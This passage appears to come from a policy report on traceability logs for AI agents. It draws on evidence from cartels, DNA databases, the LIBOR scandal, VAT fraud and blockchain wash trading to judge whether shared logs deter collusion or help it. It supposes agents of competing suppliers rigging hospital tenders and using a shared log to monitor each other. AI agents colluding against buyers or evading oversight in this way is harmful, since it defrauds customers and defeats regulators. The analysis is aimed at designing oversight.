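Peru's higher rate doesn't show that its authority is better at finding cartels. The method turns any short duration into a high rate, and the recorded durations cover only the period for which the authority had evidence. Better records could therefore lower the estimated chance of detection. This would happen if agents' logs let an authority prove that a cartel began five years earlier than it could otherwise have shown.

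### What the discovered cartels leave open

Harrington and Wei found a more basic problem with these estimates. A cartel can end because the authority catches it or because its members fall out. Let κ be the yearly chance of collapse and ρ the yearly chance that the authority discovers and convicts an active cartel. The cartel survives the year with probability (1 − κ)(1 − ρ). We can estimate this survival rate from the durations of discovered cartels, but not how much of the risk comes from collapse and how much from discovery.

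Suppose cartels end at a rate of 15% a year. Discovery could account for all of these endings, or the annual chance of discovery could be 1% and that of collapse 14.1%, which would lead to the same durations. In the simplest version of the model, where discovery is as likely for a cartel that has just collapsed as for an active one, the share of cartels never discovered is 1 − ρ/0.15, where ρ is the annual chance of discovery. That share is zero in the first case and 93% in the second. So 15% is an upper limit on the annual chance of getting caught, and the data don't show how many cartels escape. Many studies have still used 15% as the actual chance, including one of Harrington's own, according to the paper.

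Discovered cartels may also differ from the rest. Unstable cartels often break up before anyone finds them, which biases the sample towards longer-lived cartels, but easily noticed cartels are over-represented and tend to be cut short. Harrington and Wei analysed 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average, and found that the two effects largely cancelled out. The average for discovered cartels could be up to 15% lower or 10% higher than the average for all cartels. A cartel had about a 17% chance of ending in a given year, whether it collapsed or was discovered. Discovered cartels are thus a fair guide to how long cartels last, though not to how many escape discovery.

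Low odds of getting caught can still deter many firms. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, start from all the cartels that would form without a law against them. The law deters a share ω of these, and the authority detects a share σ of the rest, so it detects (1 − ω)σ of the total. If ω is 50% and σ is 20%, the authority detects 10%, and another 40% operate unnoticed. The authority would also detect 10% if the law deterred nobody and it caught one cartel in ten, or if the law deterred 90% and it caught all the rest, so the number of convictions alone doesn't show how many cartels the law deters.

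Davies and colleagues ran simulations over a wide range of assumptions, using the overcharges of legal cartels as a stand-in for overcharges without enforcement. They estimate that the law prevents two thirds of the potential harm, and at least half even under cautious assumptions. They also estimate that at least twice as much harm goes undetected as the authorities detect. They acknowledge there is very little hard evidence on the overall rate of deterrence, so these figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If they are roughly right, a traceability scheme backed by a competition authority could deter many would-be rings and still miss most of the harm done by the others.

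### Finland's register of legal cartels

Finland's first cartel law, which took effect in 1958, was meant to collect information on cartels rather than deter them, according to *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018). Most cartels remained legal, and a new government office registered them. Rigging tenders was the main exception, but the ban on it seems to have had little effect.

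Registration was partly voluntary. At first a cartel had to register only if the office asked it to, and by 1966 the office had sent 17,543 inquiries and made 500 registrations. From 1964 cartels with a formal body, such as an association, had to register without being asked. Later laws extended this duty, but the authorities rarely took anyone to court for ignoring it. Between 1959 and 1993, when a general ban took effect, more than 900 cartels entered the register, and the office kept a folder on each with its correspondence. For these cartels, the probabilities of suspicion and proof were close to 100%, but the probability of a sanction was close to zero.

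The register doesn't give a full count, because some cartels never registered and the office didn't regularly follow those that did. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) fills the gaps with a hidden Markov model, which treats each industry as either having a cartel or not in any given year, and the register as an incomplete record of which was true. The model uses the register's entries to estimate how often industries switch between the two states and how often the register would have recorded that.

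The data covered 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990, of which 134 had at least one known nationwide cartel. On average, an industry without a cartel had a 23% chance of forming one in a given year, and an existing cartel had an 88% chance of continuing. The annual chance of forming one was 6% up to 1970 and 41% afterwards. By the model's estimate, almost all manufacturing industries had a cartel by the end of the 1980s.

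Industries that were more likely to have a cartel had higher profit margins, which suggests that the cartels did harm, although Hyytinen and colleagues don't regard that test as conclusive. Two former heads of the competition authority recalled that officials saw no need to act even in clear-cut cases, especially if the cartel had registered. Members had come to see registration as "a sign of acceptability".

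Finland's experience supports only the conclusion that a record without a sanction doesn't stop collusion. Most of these firms were breaking no law and had little to hide, so their behavior doesn't show that records fail to deter collusion where it is illegal. The register also didn't necessarily cause the spread of cartels. Hyytinen and colleagues point to several other causes, including trade talks with the Soviet Union that regularly brought competing firms together and the prospect of foreign competition after a free-trade agreement in 1973.

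The ban didn't end collusion either. The American Economic Association's *Shadow business* (2018) recounts that the authorities prosecuted seven asphalt companies for running a cartel from 1994 to 2002, and that in 2016 the companies had to pay almost €35 million in damages. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment made 14 years after a cartel ends is worth only about a quarter of its amount at the time the cartel ends.

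### Offenders in DNA databases

The best evidence that traceability can deter comes from ordinary crime. Police keep databases of offenders' DNA and compare them with traces from crime scenes. A registered offender can still commit another burglary but is easier to identify afterwards.

Denmark expanded its DNA database in May 2005 to cover nearly everyone charged with a fairly serious offence. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compares men charged shortly before the change with men charged shortly after it, using 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30. The share of these men who were registered jumped from 4% to almost 40% within months, so whether a man's DNA went into the database depended largely on which side of the change he was charged. The study leaves out the summer of 2005 because the police were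 slow to apply the new rules.

Registration lowered the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. Among men facing their first charge, it fell by 71%. The effect faded with time. Over three years, the chance of a new conviction was 4.7 points lower, a drop of about an eighth, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

Convictions alone can understate deterrence, because men registered in the DNA database are also easier to catch if they reoffend. Anker and colleagues used timing to separate the two effects. A DNA analysis usually takes up to four weeks, so a charge within three weeks of a crime is unlikely to come from a database match. A fall in these quick charges therefore reflects deterrence, while changes in slower charges reflect both effects. They estimate that registration raised the chance of identifying the offender by 3 to 4 percentage points, and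 that a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7% over three years.

American data show smaller effects in the same direction. Doleac compared prisoners released just before and just after seven states began to require DNA samples from offenders like them. The requirement lowered the chance of a new conviction within five years by 17% for serious violent offenders and by 6% for serious property offenders, though the 6% fall could more easily be due to chance. These figures may understate the effect of an actual database entry, because some states had large backlogs of unanalysed samples.

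Registration alone doesn't seem to deter people. Doleac cites three studies in which public sex offender registers failed to reduce reoffending by the people listed, possibly because the stigma made it harder for them to return to normal life. A DNA profile is useful to the police because they can match it to evidence from a new crime.

How far this carries over to agents depends on whether investigators know that a crime occurred. After a burglary, the police usually do, and a DNA match can give them the name they are missing. A hospital that has received rigged bids already has the name of every bidder but doesn't know that there was a crime. In the pump example, perfect records add only €3.2 million to the expected penalty, because investigators suspect the ring 20% of the time. If victims always noticed the harm and reported it, the same records would add €16 million.

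Traceability should therefore deter best where the harm is obvious and only the culprit is unknown, as when an unidentified agent empties a customer's account. In the Danish scheme, offenders also had no control over enforcement, since the police took the samples, a university laboratory analysed them, and the courts passed sentence. A burglar can't control what the database holds about him, whereas in current designs for agents the deployer keeps its own log.

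## Checking whether shared records help the colluders

If A, B and C can all read D's log, each can check whether the other two are keeping to their agreement. They need this check because each could profit by cheating the others. A log that rarely exposes a ring to the authorities may therefore still help its members keep colluding.

### Why colluders have to watch each other

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that firms that agree on a high price will struggle to maintain it unless they know a good deal about each other's sales. Each firm benefits from the high price but can earn even more by secretly undercutting the others. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) explains the standard model of this problem.

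Every member colludes until it discovers that another has cheated, and from then on it competes. A member earns *π*ᶜ a year while the ring holds, *π*ᴰ in a year when it cheats unnoticed, and *π*ᴺ in a year of competition, with *π*ᴰ > *π*ᶜ > *π*ᴺ. The temptation *T* = *π*ᴰ − *π*ᶜ is what a year of cheating adds to its profit. The loss *L* = *π*ᶜ − *π*ᴺ is what it then gives up in every later year. If a euro next year is worth *δ* today, all those later losses together are worth *L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), and the ring holds if

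*L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T*, or equivalently *δ* ≥ *T*/(*T* + *L*).

Suppose the three suppliers also fix the price of pumps for private clinics, which negotiate in confidence. Each supplier earns €1 million a year more than it would under competition. B could undercut the other two, take nearly all their customers and earn €3 million more than under competition, so *T* is €2 million and *L* is €1 million. At a discount rate of 10% a year, *δ* is 0.91 and the future losses are worth €10 million. If A and C notice within a year, B has no reason to cheat.

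But confidential discounts can stay hidden for longer. If B can cheat for *k* years before anyone notices, the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ *T*/(*T* + *L*). The ring survives a delay of four years (0.91⁴ = 0.68, just above two thirds) but not five. Detection may also be uncertain. If the others notice a year's cheating with probability *i*, the ring holds if *δ* ≥ *T*/(*T* + *iL*), so here *i* must be at least 20%. A shared log that shows every sale the same day would remove both the delay and the uncertainty, so it could stabilise a ring that would otherwise have collapsed.

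Better information for buyers has a less certain effect. If clinics can compare prices easily, a cheating supplier attracts more customers, which raises *T*. But easy comparison also makes competition fiercer after the ring breaks up, which raises *L*. Overgaard and Møllgaard report a consensus in the policy literature that informing buyers helps competition on balance, provided the sellers don't learn as much. They add that this condition is hard to meet, because sellers can usually read whatever buyers can.

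Colluders also have to agree on a price before they can enforce it. Eight American airlines owned a company that circulated their fares daily, including fares with future start or end dates. An airline could announce that a cheap fare would end on a certain day and withdraw the announcement if the others didn't follow. Since nobody had bought a ticket on those terms, the proposal cost the airline nothing. The airlines gave up these dates in a settlement with the US government. A log in which agents can post bids and later withdraw them would let them negotiate in a similar way.

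### Concrete prices in Denmark

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes what happened when Denmark's competition authority published the prices of ready-mixed concrete. Suppliers posted list prices but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect the invoice prices of two grades from 18 plants in three regions and publish them, plant by plant, roughly every quarter. It hoped that builders would use the figures to bargain.

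Average prices of the two grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was only 1–2%. The rise was steepest around Aarhus, where four of the plants had almost the whole market. Their prices rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994, soon after the first figures came out. Before that, prices had differed by up to 30% from the local average. By late 1995 they differed by only 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

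Albaek and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Higher demand.** Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it stayed below its 1991 level.
- **Lack of capacity.** In 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity.
- **Higher costs.** Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement, the main ingredient, became cheaper.

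Albaek and colleagues conclude that publication probably reduced competition by exposing the discounts. The regional pattern fits this. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. But the researchers had no data on prices before January 1994 or in regions without publication, so they couldn't compare the rise with what would have happened otherwise. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

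If the suppliers' trade association had circulated prices itself, any firm giving secret discounts would have had a reason to misreport them. The authority solved this problem for the firms by collecting real invoices. A tamper-evident log of signed bids would be at least as reliable as those invoices.

Mandatory disclosure doesn't always raise prices. In 2015 Israel required supermarket chains to post their shop prices online, and the economists Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that prices then fell by about 4–5%. A chain could already learn its rivals' prices by sending someone to read the shelves, so shoppers probably learned more from the new rule than the chains did. In Denmark, publication gave each supplier information it could not have found by itself. Bids in D's log are more like the Danish discounts than the supermarket prices.

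### Rings that paid for their own monitoring

Some cartels have paid an outsider to keep their records. Three producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics, hired AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich. It kept their original agreement in its safe, calculated how far each firm's market share differed from its quota, and organised their meetings. It also reimbursed their travel costs so the trips would not show up in the companies' accounts.

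The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000 in 2003. In 2009 it fined the firm €348,000 for serving two cartels in plastic additives by supplying sales data and offering to mediate when the producers disagreed. AC-Treuhand objected that it didn't trade in the markets concerned, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the 2009 fine in 2015. D would face a similar risk if it knowingly did such work for the pump suppliers.

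In the 1990s, shipping lines with about 70% of the trade between Northern Europe and the United States proposed to agree on common rates and set up an "Enforcement Authority". According to Overgaard and Møllgaard, the authority could have seen all of a member's documents on the shared trade and fined the member up to $150,000 for breaking the price agreements, and more for repeated offences. The European Commission prohibited the agreement in 1998 and fined the companies €273 million, but a court annulled the fines because the companies had told the Commission about their plans.

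These firms wanted access to documents, independent checks and certain penalties, which are also the main features of the schemes proposed for agents. A scheme that shows every participant the same log could provide colluders with the first two at no cost.

### What a shared ledger tells its keepers

Cong and He (2017), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, model how shared records could help colluders even when the entries are encrypted. Two established sellers collude. In each period, customers turn up with probability *λ*, and each seller sees only its own customers. A seller without customers can't tell whether there was no demand or its rival undercut it. To deter cheating, the sellers must start a price war in either case, so ordinary slumps interrupt the collusion and make it less profitable.

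Suppose the sellers record their deals on a blockchain and help maintain it. They receive a request to confirm each transaction, and even if the request is encrypted, they can tell that a sale took place. A seller without customers therefore knows whether its rival had any, and the two need a price war only when one of them has actually cheated.

If price wars last forever, collusion requires *λδ*/(1 − *λδ*) ≥ *R* without the blockchain, but only *λδ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *R* with it. *R* is the most a seller can gain by cheating once, divided by its average extra profit from collusion in a period with customers. If customers come in 80% of periods (*λ* = 0.8) and *R* is 3, the sellers need a *δ* of at least 0.94 to collude without the blockchain, but 0.79 is enough with it.

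The technology can also strengthen competition. Buyers in the model distrust newcomers, who may take the money and deliver nothing. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that makes payments automatically, can hold the money until delivery, so an honest newcomer can enter the market. Prices may end up lower or higher than before, because the newcomer may also join the collusion.

Cong and He's main remedy is to separate the record-keepers from the users, so that sellers never see the requests. They concede that firms in the same industry are often the best qualified to check a record. Involving the sellers only occasionally is not enough, because if each of 500 transactions has a 1% chance of going to a particular seller for confirmation, that seller has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. They also suggest giving a regulator its own copy of the ledger, so that it knows as much as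 the colluders do.

The model fits private sales better than tenders. When the hospital invites bids, all the suppliers know there is a customer, and if the hospital announces the winner, A learns immediately that B has bid out of turn. The log adds little to that, but A could learn a lot from it about discounts to private clinics.

### Smart contracts as a substitute for trust

Colluders can't ask a court to enforce their agreement. In *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, Schrepel (2019) argues that a smart contract could take the court's place. In one of his hypotheticals, four companies each pay ten tokens into a common pot, which a program redistributes according to how well each has kept to the agreement. A company that deviates has to pay in more to compensate the others. Unlike a price war, which hurts everyone, this penalty affects only the company that cheats. This could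 matter a lot, since about half of the collusive agreements in research Schrepel cites ended because of internal conflict.

He describes two effects of a blockchain on collusion. The "visibility effect" is that members see more of each other's conduct. The "opacity effect" is that outsiders see less, because users appear under pseudonyms and a private blockchain may be entirely secret. He expects that members who trust the program will be less likely to confess to an authority.

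Schrepel also sees limits. A program can enforce only terms that someone has written down in advance, and it adapts badly when the market changes. Members can still cheat outside the blockchain. High prices remain visible in the market, and authorities can still receive complaints and seize computers. He therefore expects collusion to become more common and more profitable, but doesn't necessarily expect cartels to last longer. He made these predictions in 2019 from invented scenarios, not from known cartels that used a blockchain.

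The opacity effect should be weaker in a log for agents, because every identity can be traced to a legal owner. Schrepel doubts that revealing users' identities or giving regulators a copy is a good solution for blockchains in general, because he thinks such measures either don't work or destroy what makes the technology useful. That objection is weaker here, because a traceability scheme doesn't need anonymous users. The visibility effect is just as strong if the suppliers can read each other's entries.

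### RealPage and shared rental data

American courts have been handling a related problem in housing. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters and the US government accused it of using confidential data from competing landlords to help those landlords raise rents. The case concerns setting prices as well as monitoring them, but here too competitors gave their private records to a shared service.

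RealPage and the Department of Justice announced a settlement in November 2025 (Rico, 2025), and the court approved it in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms. The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only once they are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. According to the Department of Justice, the company also may not survey landlords for confidential data or discuss market trends based on such data with them.

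Renters also sued RealPage and many landlords. The defendants who settled agreed to pay $359.9 million in total but deny any wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved the deal. A separate suit by the District of Columbia is still open, and a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The settlements therefore don't establish that sharing the data was illegal, though they give designers some practical rules.

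### Who may read the log, and who runs it

For the pump suppliers, these cases suggest restricting access to D's log roughly as follows:

| Reader | What it sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | All bids in its own tenders | After the bidding deadline |
| The competition authority | Every entry, with the documents behind it | Immediately |
| A, B and C | Their own entries | Immediately |
| Witnesses | Only the log's root hashes | At fixed times |
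| The public | Averages across many buyers and suppliers | After a year or more |

Because of these limits, an honest fourth supplier that suspects a ring can't search the log for patterns, and neither can a journalist. The scheme therefore depends on the authority searching the log. A losing bidder can't check that the hospital chose the best offer, though D can prove to the bidder that its own bid is in the log.

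Hashing the bids doesn't solve the problem. If an entry holds only the hash of a price, a competitor can hash every plausible price and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each bid before hashing it prevents this, but colluders are willing to show each other their bids. If C can read the hashes, B can give C its bid and random number, and C can verify that B submitted that bid.

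Even B's own receipt from D could serve this purpose if it identifies the bid, since B can show it to C. D could give the receipt only to the hospital, but then B would have no proof if D suppressed its bid. Receipts for bidders make sense if the greater danger is that D favours one supplier, but they are harder to justify if the suppliers are more likely to collude with each other.

Delay alone is a weak protection. The 12 months in the RealPage settlement may be enough for rents, which change quickly. In the clinic example, however, the ring survives even when its members need four years to discover cheating. A five-year delay would break it, but by then the figures would be of little use to clinics looking for a fair price. The authority and the hospital should see the figures without delay.

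When there are few suppliers, an average price can reveal that one of them has cut its price. Suppose A, B and C sell equal numbers of pumps to clinics at €3,000 each, and B secretly drops its price to €2,700. The published average falls to €2,900, and A and C both know that someone has cheated. With only two suppliers, each could calculate the other's price exactly. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), a settlement with one of the landlords in the RealPage case, addresses this problem by providing that data on a property can count as sensitive even when combined with data from others. D should publish an average only if it covers enough suppliers that one price cut barely moves it. The authority still needs the individual bids, because averages would also hide the patterns it is looking for.

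D itself sees everything, so the suppliers should not own it or sit on its board. It should also not sell them market reports or advice, which could turn it into another AC-Treuhand. This separation deprives D of help from the people who know the pump market best, so it may have to hire its own experts to spot an implausible record.

None of these rules prevents A, B and C from setting up their own private ledger, but they would have to pay for it and trust whoever runs it. The ledger would also contain the agreement itself, which is the evidence D's log lacks, and any of the three could hand it to the authority.

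## Fraud rings that left full records

From about 2005, traders at several of the world's largest banks typed their collusive agreements into chat and email systems that they knew their employers recorded, even though investigators could obtain such records. Other fraudsters have left full records in tax invoices or on public blockchains. Some of these records deterred fraud, while others made little difference for years.

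### Interest rates and currency prices

LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was supposed to reflect what banks paid to borrow from each other. Each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m., as Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions* explains. The dollar panel had 16 banks for most of this period. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight.

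Bank employees supplied the answers, and some of their colleagues traded contracts whose value depended on LIBOR. If a bank raises its answer by a hundredth of a percentage point and stays among the middle eight, LIBOR rises by an eighth of that. A trader who receives interest at LIBOR on $10 billion then gains about $31,000 over three months. The other party to the contract loses the same amount but can't read the trader's message asking for the higher answer.

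In 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority reported at least 173 such requests by traders about dollar LIBOR at Barclays between 2005 and 2009. At UBS it found at least 2,000 written requests, involving at least 45 people. Compliance staff at either bank could have read them at any time, but the pressure to investigate came from newspapers, which reported in 2008 that several banks' answers looked too low for a banking crisis. (The next section covers economists' statistical tests of the same rates.) American regulators then demanded the banks' records. They were looking for banks that had hidden their own weakness, and they also found the traders' requests. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million and UBS about $1.5 billion.

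Currency traders behaved in much the same way. Many clients asked their banks to exchange money at the "4 p.m. fix", a rate calculated from trades made around that minute in London. In private chat rooms, traders at competing banks told each other how much their clients had ordered, which helped them time their own trades to move the rate. Members of one room called it "The Cartel". Bloomberg made the practice public in June 2013, in a report that relied on interviews with traders. In 2015 four banks pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that had run from December 2007 to January 2013 and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal fines.

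Prosecutors had less success with the individuals. Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, received 14 years in prison in 2015, later reduced to 11, and served five and a half, according to *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions* by the CCRC, the British body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. Carlo Palombo received four years for manipulating EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. In January 2022 an American appeals court reversed the convictions of two other LIBOR traders because prosecutors had not proved that the banks' answers were false. That ruling led the CCRC to send both British cases back to the courts (UK Supreme Court, 2025). The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025, in *R v Hayes* and *R v Palombo* (2025).

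Nobody disputed that Hayes had sent the messages. He admitted asking for answers that would help his trades, but said he had only asked for rates within the range that the bank could honestly give. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, an answer influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion. An answer was therefore false only if the person giving it didn't believe it, and the jury should have decided whether he did. The court added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes. The British investigation had produced nine convictions, and five of the others may be unsafe, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025). In the currency case, a New York jury acquitted three members of "The Cartel"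 in 2018, although prosecutors had their chats.

An agent's log could lead to the same argument. If it contains the instruction to stay above €1.25 million, supplier B will reply that the instruction reflected an honest view of its costs. The designer of a traceability scheme can avoid some of these disputes by writing rules that don't depend on anyone's state of mind, such as "No agent may contact a competitor's agent about an open tender." A single logged message is enough to prove a breach of that rule.

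Colluders in other settings may be less open than the traders, who had seen years of similar messages go unpunished. Many of the traders regarded the requests as normal. After the scandals, several banks closed the chat rooms they shared with competitors. Since 2021, American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees discussed business on private messaging apps that the firms didn't record. Most of those fines had nothing to do with collusion, but colluders could use the same apps to keep their messages out of company records.

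### Invoices between real firms in Chile

Under value-added tax (VAT), a seller gains by understating a sale on the invoice, while a business buying the goods gains by overstating it. This is because a firm pays tax on its sales and deducts the tax on its purchases. At Chile's rate of 19%, a supplier that sells goods for 1,000,000 pesos to a shop owes 190,000 pesos, and the shop deducts the same amount. If they write 600,000 on the invoice instead, the supplier saves 76,000 pesos and the shop loses a deduction of 76,000. The shop therefore has no reason to accept the false invoice unless the supplier compensates it, which would cancel the supplier's saving. The shop's own customers can't deduct the tax, so they don't care whether they get a receipt.

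In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) used an experiment with 445,734 Chilean firms to test whether this paper trail deters evasion. The tax authority sent about 102,000 of them a letter saying they had been selected for analysis and could face an audit if it found irregularities. The median VAT payment rose by about 12% at first, but the effect disappeared after about 15 months. Letters that appealed to civic duty or advertised the authority's website had no comparable effect.

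To isolate the role of the invoices, Pomeranz looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The letter increased by 1.33 percentage points the share of firms that declared higher consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. A buyer's invoice can expose the seller in an audit, so if firms had been cheating equally on both kinds of sale, the letter should have had more effect on sales to firms. The smaller effect suggests that firms were already declaring most of their sales to other firms.

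This evidence is indirect, since the two kinds of sale may differ in other ways and some firms may have thought the letter was about retail sales. A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Pomeranz had the authority warn half of a group of 5,600 very small firms, all suspected of evasion, that an audit was coming. Auditors reached only 27% of the firms, partly because of an earthquake, but those firms' books listed 2,829 trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms began to declare more VAT than suppliers of the others, while customers showed no significant change. A firm that expects an audit wants proper invoices for its purchases, which forces its suppliers to declare the sales.

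Most of these invoices were in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit. Enforcement therefore required the threat of an audit, but not constant surveillance. For that reason, Pomeranz calls "self-enforcement", the usual term for this property of VAT, misleading. Official estimates still put VAT evasion in Chile at 12% to 27% in the years after 1990.

### Fake suppliers in Ecuador

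An invoice stops working as a check when the seller doesn't intend to pay tax. In many countries, firms can buy invoices from a "ghost firm", which has an official tax number but supplies no goods or services. VoxEU's *Ghosting the tax authority* explains that the client deducts the invented cost from its taxable income and the ghost firm pays no tax on the invented sale, so both benefit at the state's expense.

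*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) examines this trade in Ecuador, where firms must list their purchases, with valid invoice numbers, to claim deductions. The tax authority therefore held a record of each fake purchase. Between 2010 and 2015, about one firm in ten used invoices from at least one of 811 identified ghost firms, for purchases worth $2.1 billion. The clients were mostly established businesses, and large firms were more likely to take part than small ones. In 2015, fake purchases made up 14% of the total value of purchases these clients reported.

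The fraud left visible patterns. Clients recorded more than twice as many ghost purchases in December as in an average month of the first half of the year, probably because by then they knew how much profit they needed to hide. Of the ghost purchases, 6.5% were exact multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of purchases from real firms. Many were also just under $5,000, the amount above which Ecuador required payment through a bank. Paying through a bank would have created a record that neither party controlled and required them to move the money.

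The authority didn't know about these patterns when it started looking for ghost firms in 2016. It used audits, whistleblowers and tax records to look for firms that other firms listed as large suppliers but that declared little or no income. It then tried to contact them, published the names of those it couldn't reach and gave those firms a chance to prove they existed.

Pursuing the ghost firms would have achieved little, since their registered owners could be dead or victims of identity theft, so the authority wrote to their clients instead. It sent 2,382 notices to 1,589 companies. The notices listed the rejected deductions and gave the companies ten business days to correct their tax returns. Within 90 days, 25.4% of the notices had led to a correction, and the companies declared an extra $20.6 million in tax. That was about 1% of the value of the fake purchases, although the tax evaded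 was only a fraction of that value. Sending the notices cost almost nothing once the authority had identified the ghost firms.

Companies that responded cut the disputed costs by 98 cents for every dollar in the notice, but raised other costs, such as labour, so total costs fell by only 72 cents. An earlier campaign in Ecuador was less effective. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* that companies confronted with undeclared revenue declared it, but raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar. Checking one entry in an agent's log may similarly move the fraud to an entry that nobody else can check.

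### Missing traders in the European Union

Goods sold from one EU country to another carry no VAT, which lets a firm collect the tax from its customer and disappear. Suppose firm M buys phones abroad for €1 million and sells them at home for €950,000 plus 20% VAT. The buyer pays €1.14 million and deducts the €190,000 of VAT. M disappears without paying the €190,000 to the state and keeps €140,000. The buyer gets the phones for €50,000 less than the market price, so it has little reason to ask questions. If an accomplice then sells the phones back abroad, the same goods can go round many times, which is why people call this a carousel.

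*VAT Compliance Gap Due to Missing Trader Intra-Community (MTIC) Fraud* estimates that such schemes cost EU countries between €12.5 billion and €32.8 billion a year from 2010 to 2023. Peeters (2026), in *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud*, puts the total gap between VAT due and VAT collected at €128 billion. Van der Hel-van Dijk and Griffioen (2025), in *Intra-Community VAT Fraud*, argue that the often-quoted figure of €50 billion for cross-border fraud alone is too high because the methods behind it are flawed. Even on the lower estimates, the share of VAT revenue lost stayed roughly stable for 14 years, although the fraud depends on issuing invoices.

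In April 2021 a tax office in Coimbra, Portugal, became suspicious of a company that sold phones and other electronics. It passed the case to the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which investigates crimes against the EU's finances. The invoices and tax returns seemed to be in order when viewed from Portugal alone, according to EPPO's *Operation Admiral*. Prosecutors who combined records from several countries eventually linked the company to nearly 9,000 other firms and more than 600 people. By December 2022 they had made 24 arrests and seized €67 million, according to EPPO's *Largest VAT fraud investigated in EU* (2022). That was about 3% of the estimated €2.2 billion in damage. EPPO's *Investigation Admiral 2.0* later raised the estimate to €2.9 billion and described a connected ring that had caused a further €297 million in losses.

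Recovery is generally poor. At the end of 2025, the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) had 3,602 open cases with an estimated damage of €67.27 billion, two thirds of it from VAT and customs fraud, according to its *Customs and VAT fraud are reshaping the criminal ecosystem in the EU* (2026). It froze €289 million in assets that year, less than half a percent of the damage. The comparison is a little unfair because the damage built up over several years, but most of the money is probably gone. Private parties submitted two thirds of the reports the office received in 2025.

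Delay is a large part of the problem. According to VATupdate's *Mind the Gap* (2025), which summarises a European Commission report, Eurofisc, a network of national tax officials, is good at spotting cross-border fraud, but national authorities often take too long to cancel the VAT numbers of the firms involved. Faster records seem to help. VATCalc's *EU Parliament VAT fraud briefing* cites an estimate that digital reporting of transactions brought in an extra €19–28 billion of VAT between 2014 and 2019. The EU plans a common system for cross-border sales by 2030. A log of agents' actions would have the same advantage over paper records, as long as someone can suspend an agent's certificate within hours.

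### Public blockchains

Anyone can read every transfer on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, and nobody can delete one. The accounts have no names, but the links between them are visible. Such a blockchain is the closest existing equivalent to the complete, tamper-evident log that researchers propose for agents.

Public blockchain records have not prevented wash trading, which means trading with oneself or an accomplice to make an asset look popular. In 2021, Friedhelm Victor and Andrea Marie Weintraud reported wash trades worth at least $159 million on two early exchanges that recorded their trades on Ethereum. The trades affected more than 30% of the tokens on each exchange. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found 262 users who had each sold digital artworks more than 25 times in 2021 to accounts they had funded themselves. 110 of them made a combined profit of $8.9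 million, presumably from buyers who took the earlier sales for real demand. The buyers could have checked who had funded those accounts, but few people do that before buying digital art.

The problem seems worse where the operator keeps the record. Lin William Cong and colleagues estimated that wash trades made up more than 70% of the volume that unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges reported from their own books. An agent log with verified owners would do better than either kind of record, because it would immediately show when one company was on both sides of a trade. But if A, B and C passed a worthless security around, the log would show sales between three separate companies.

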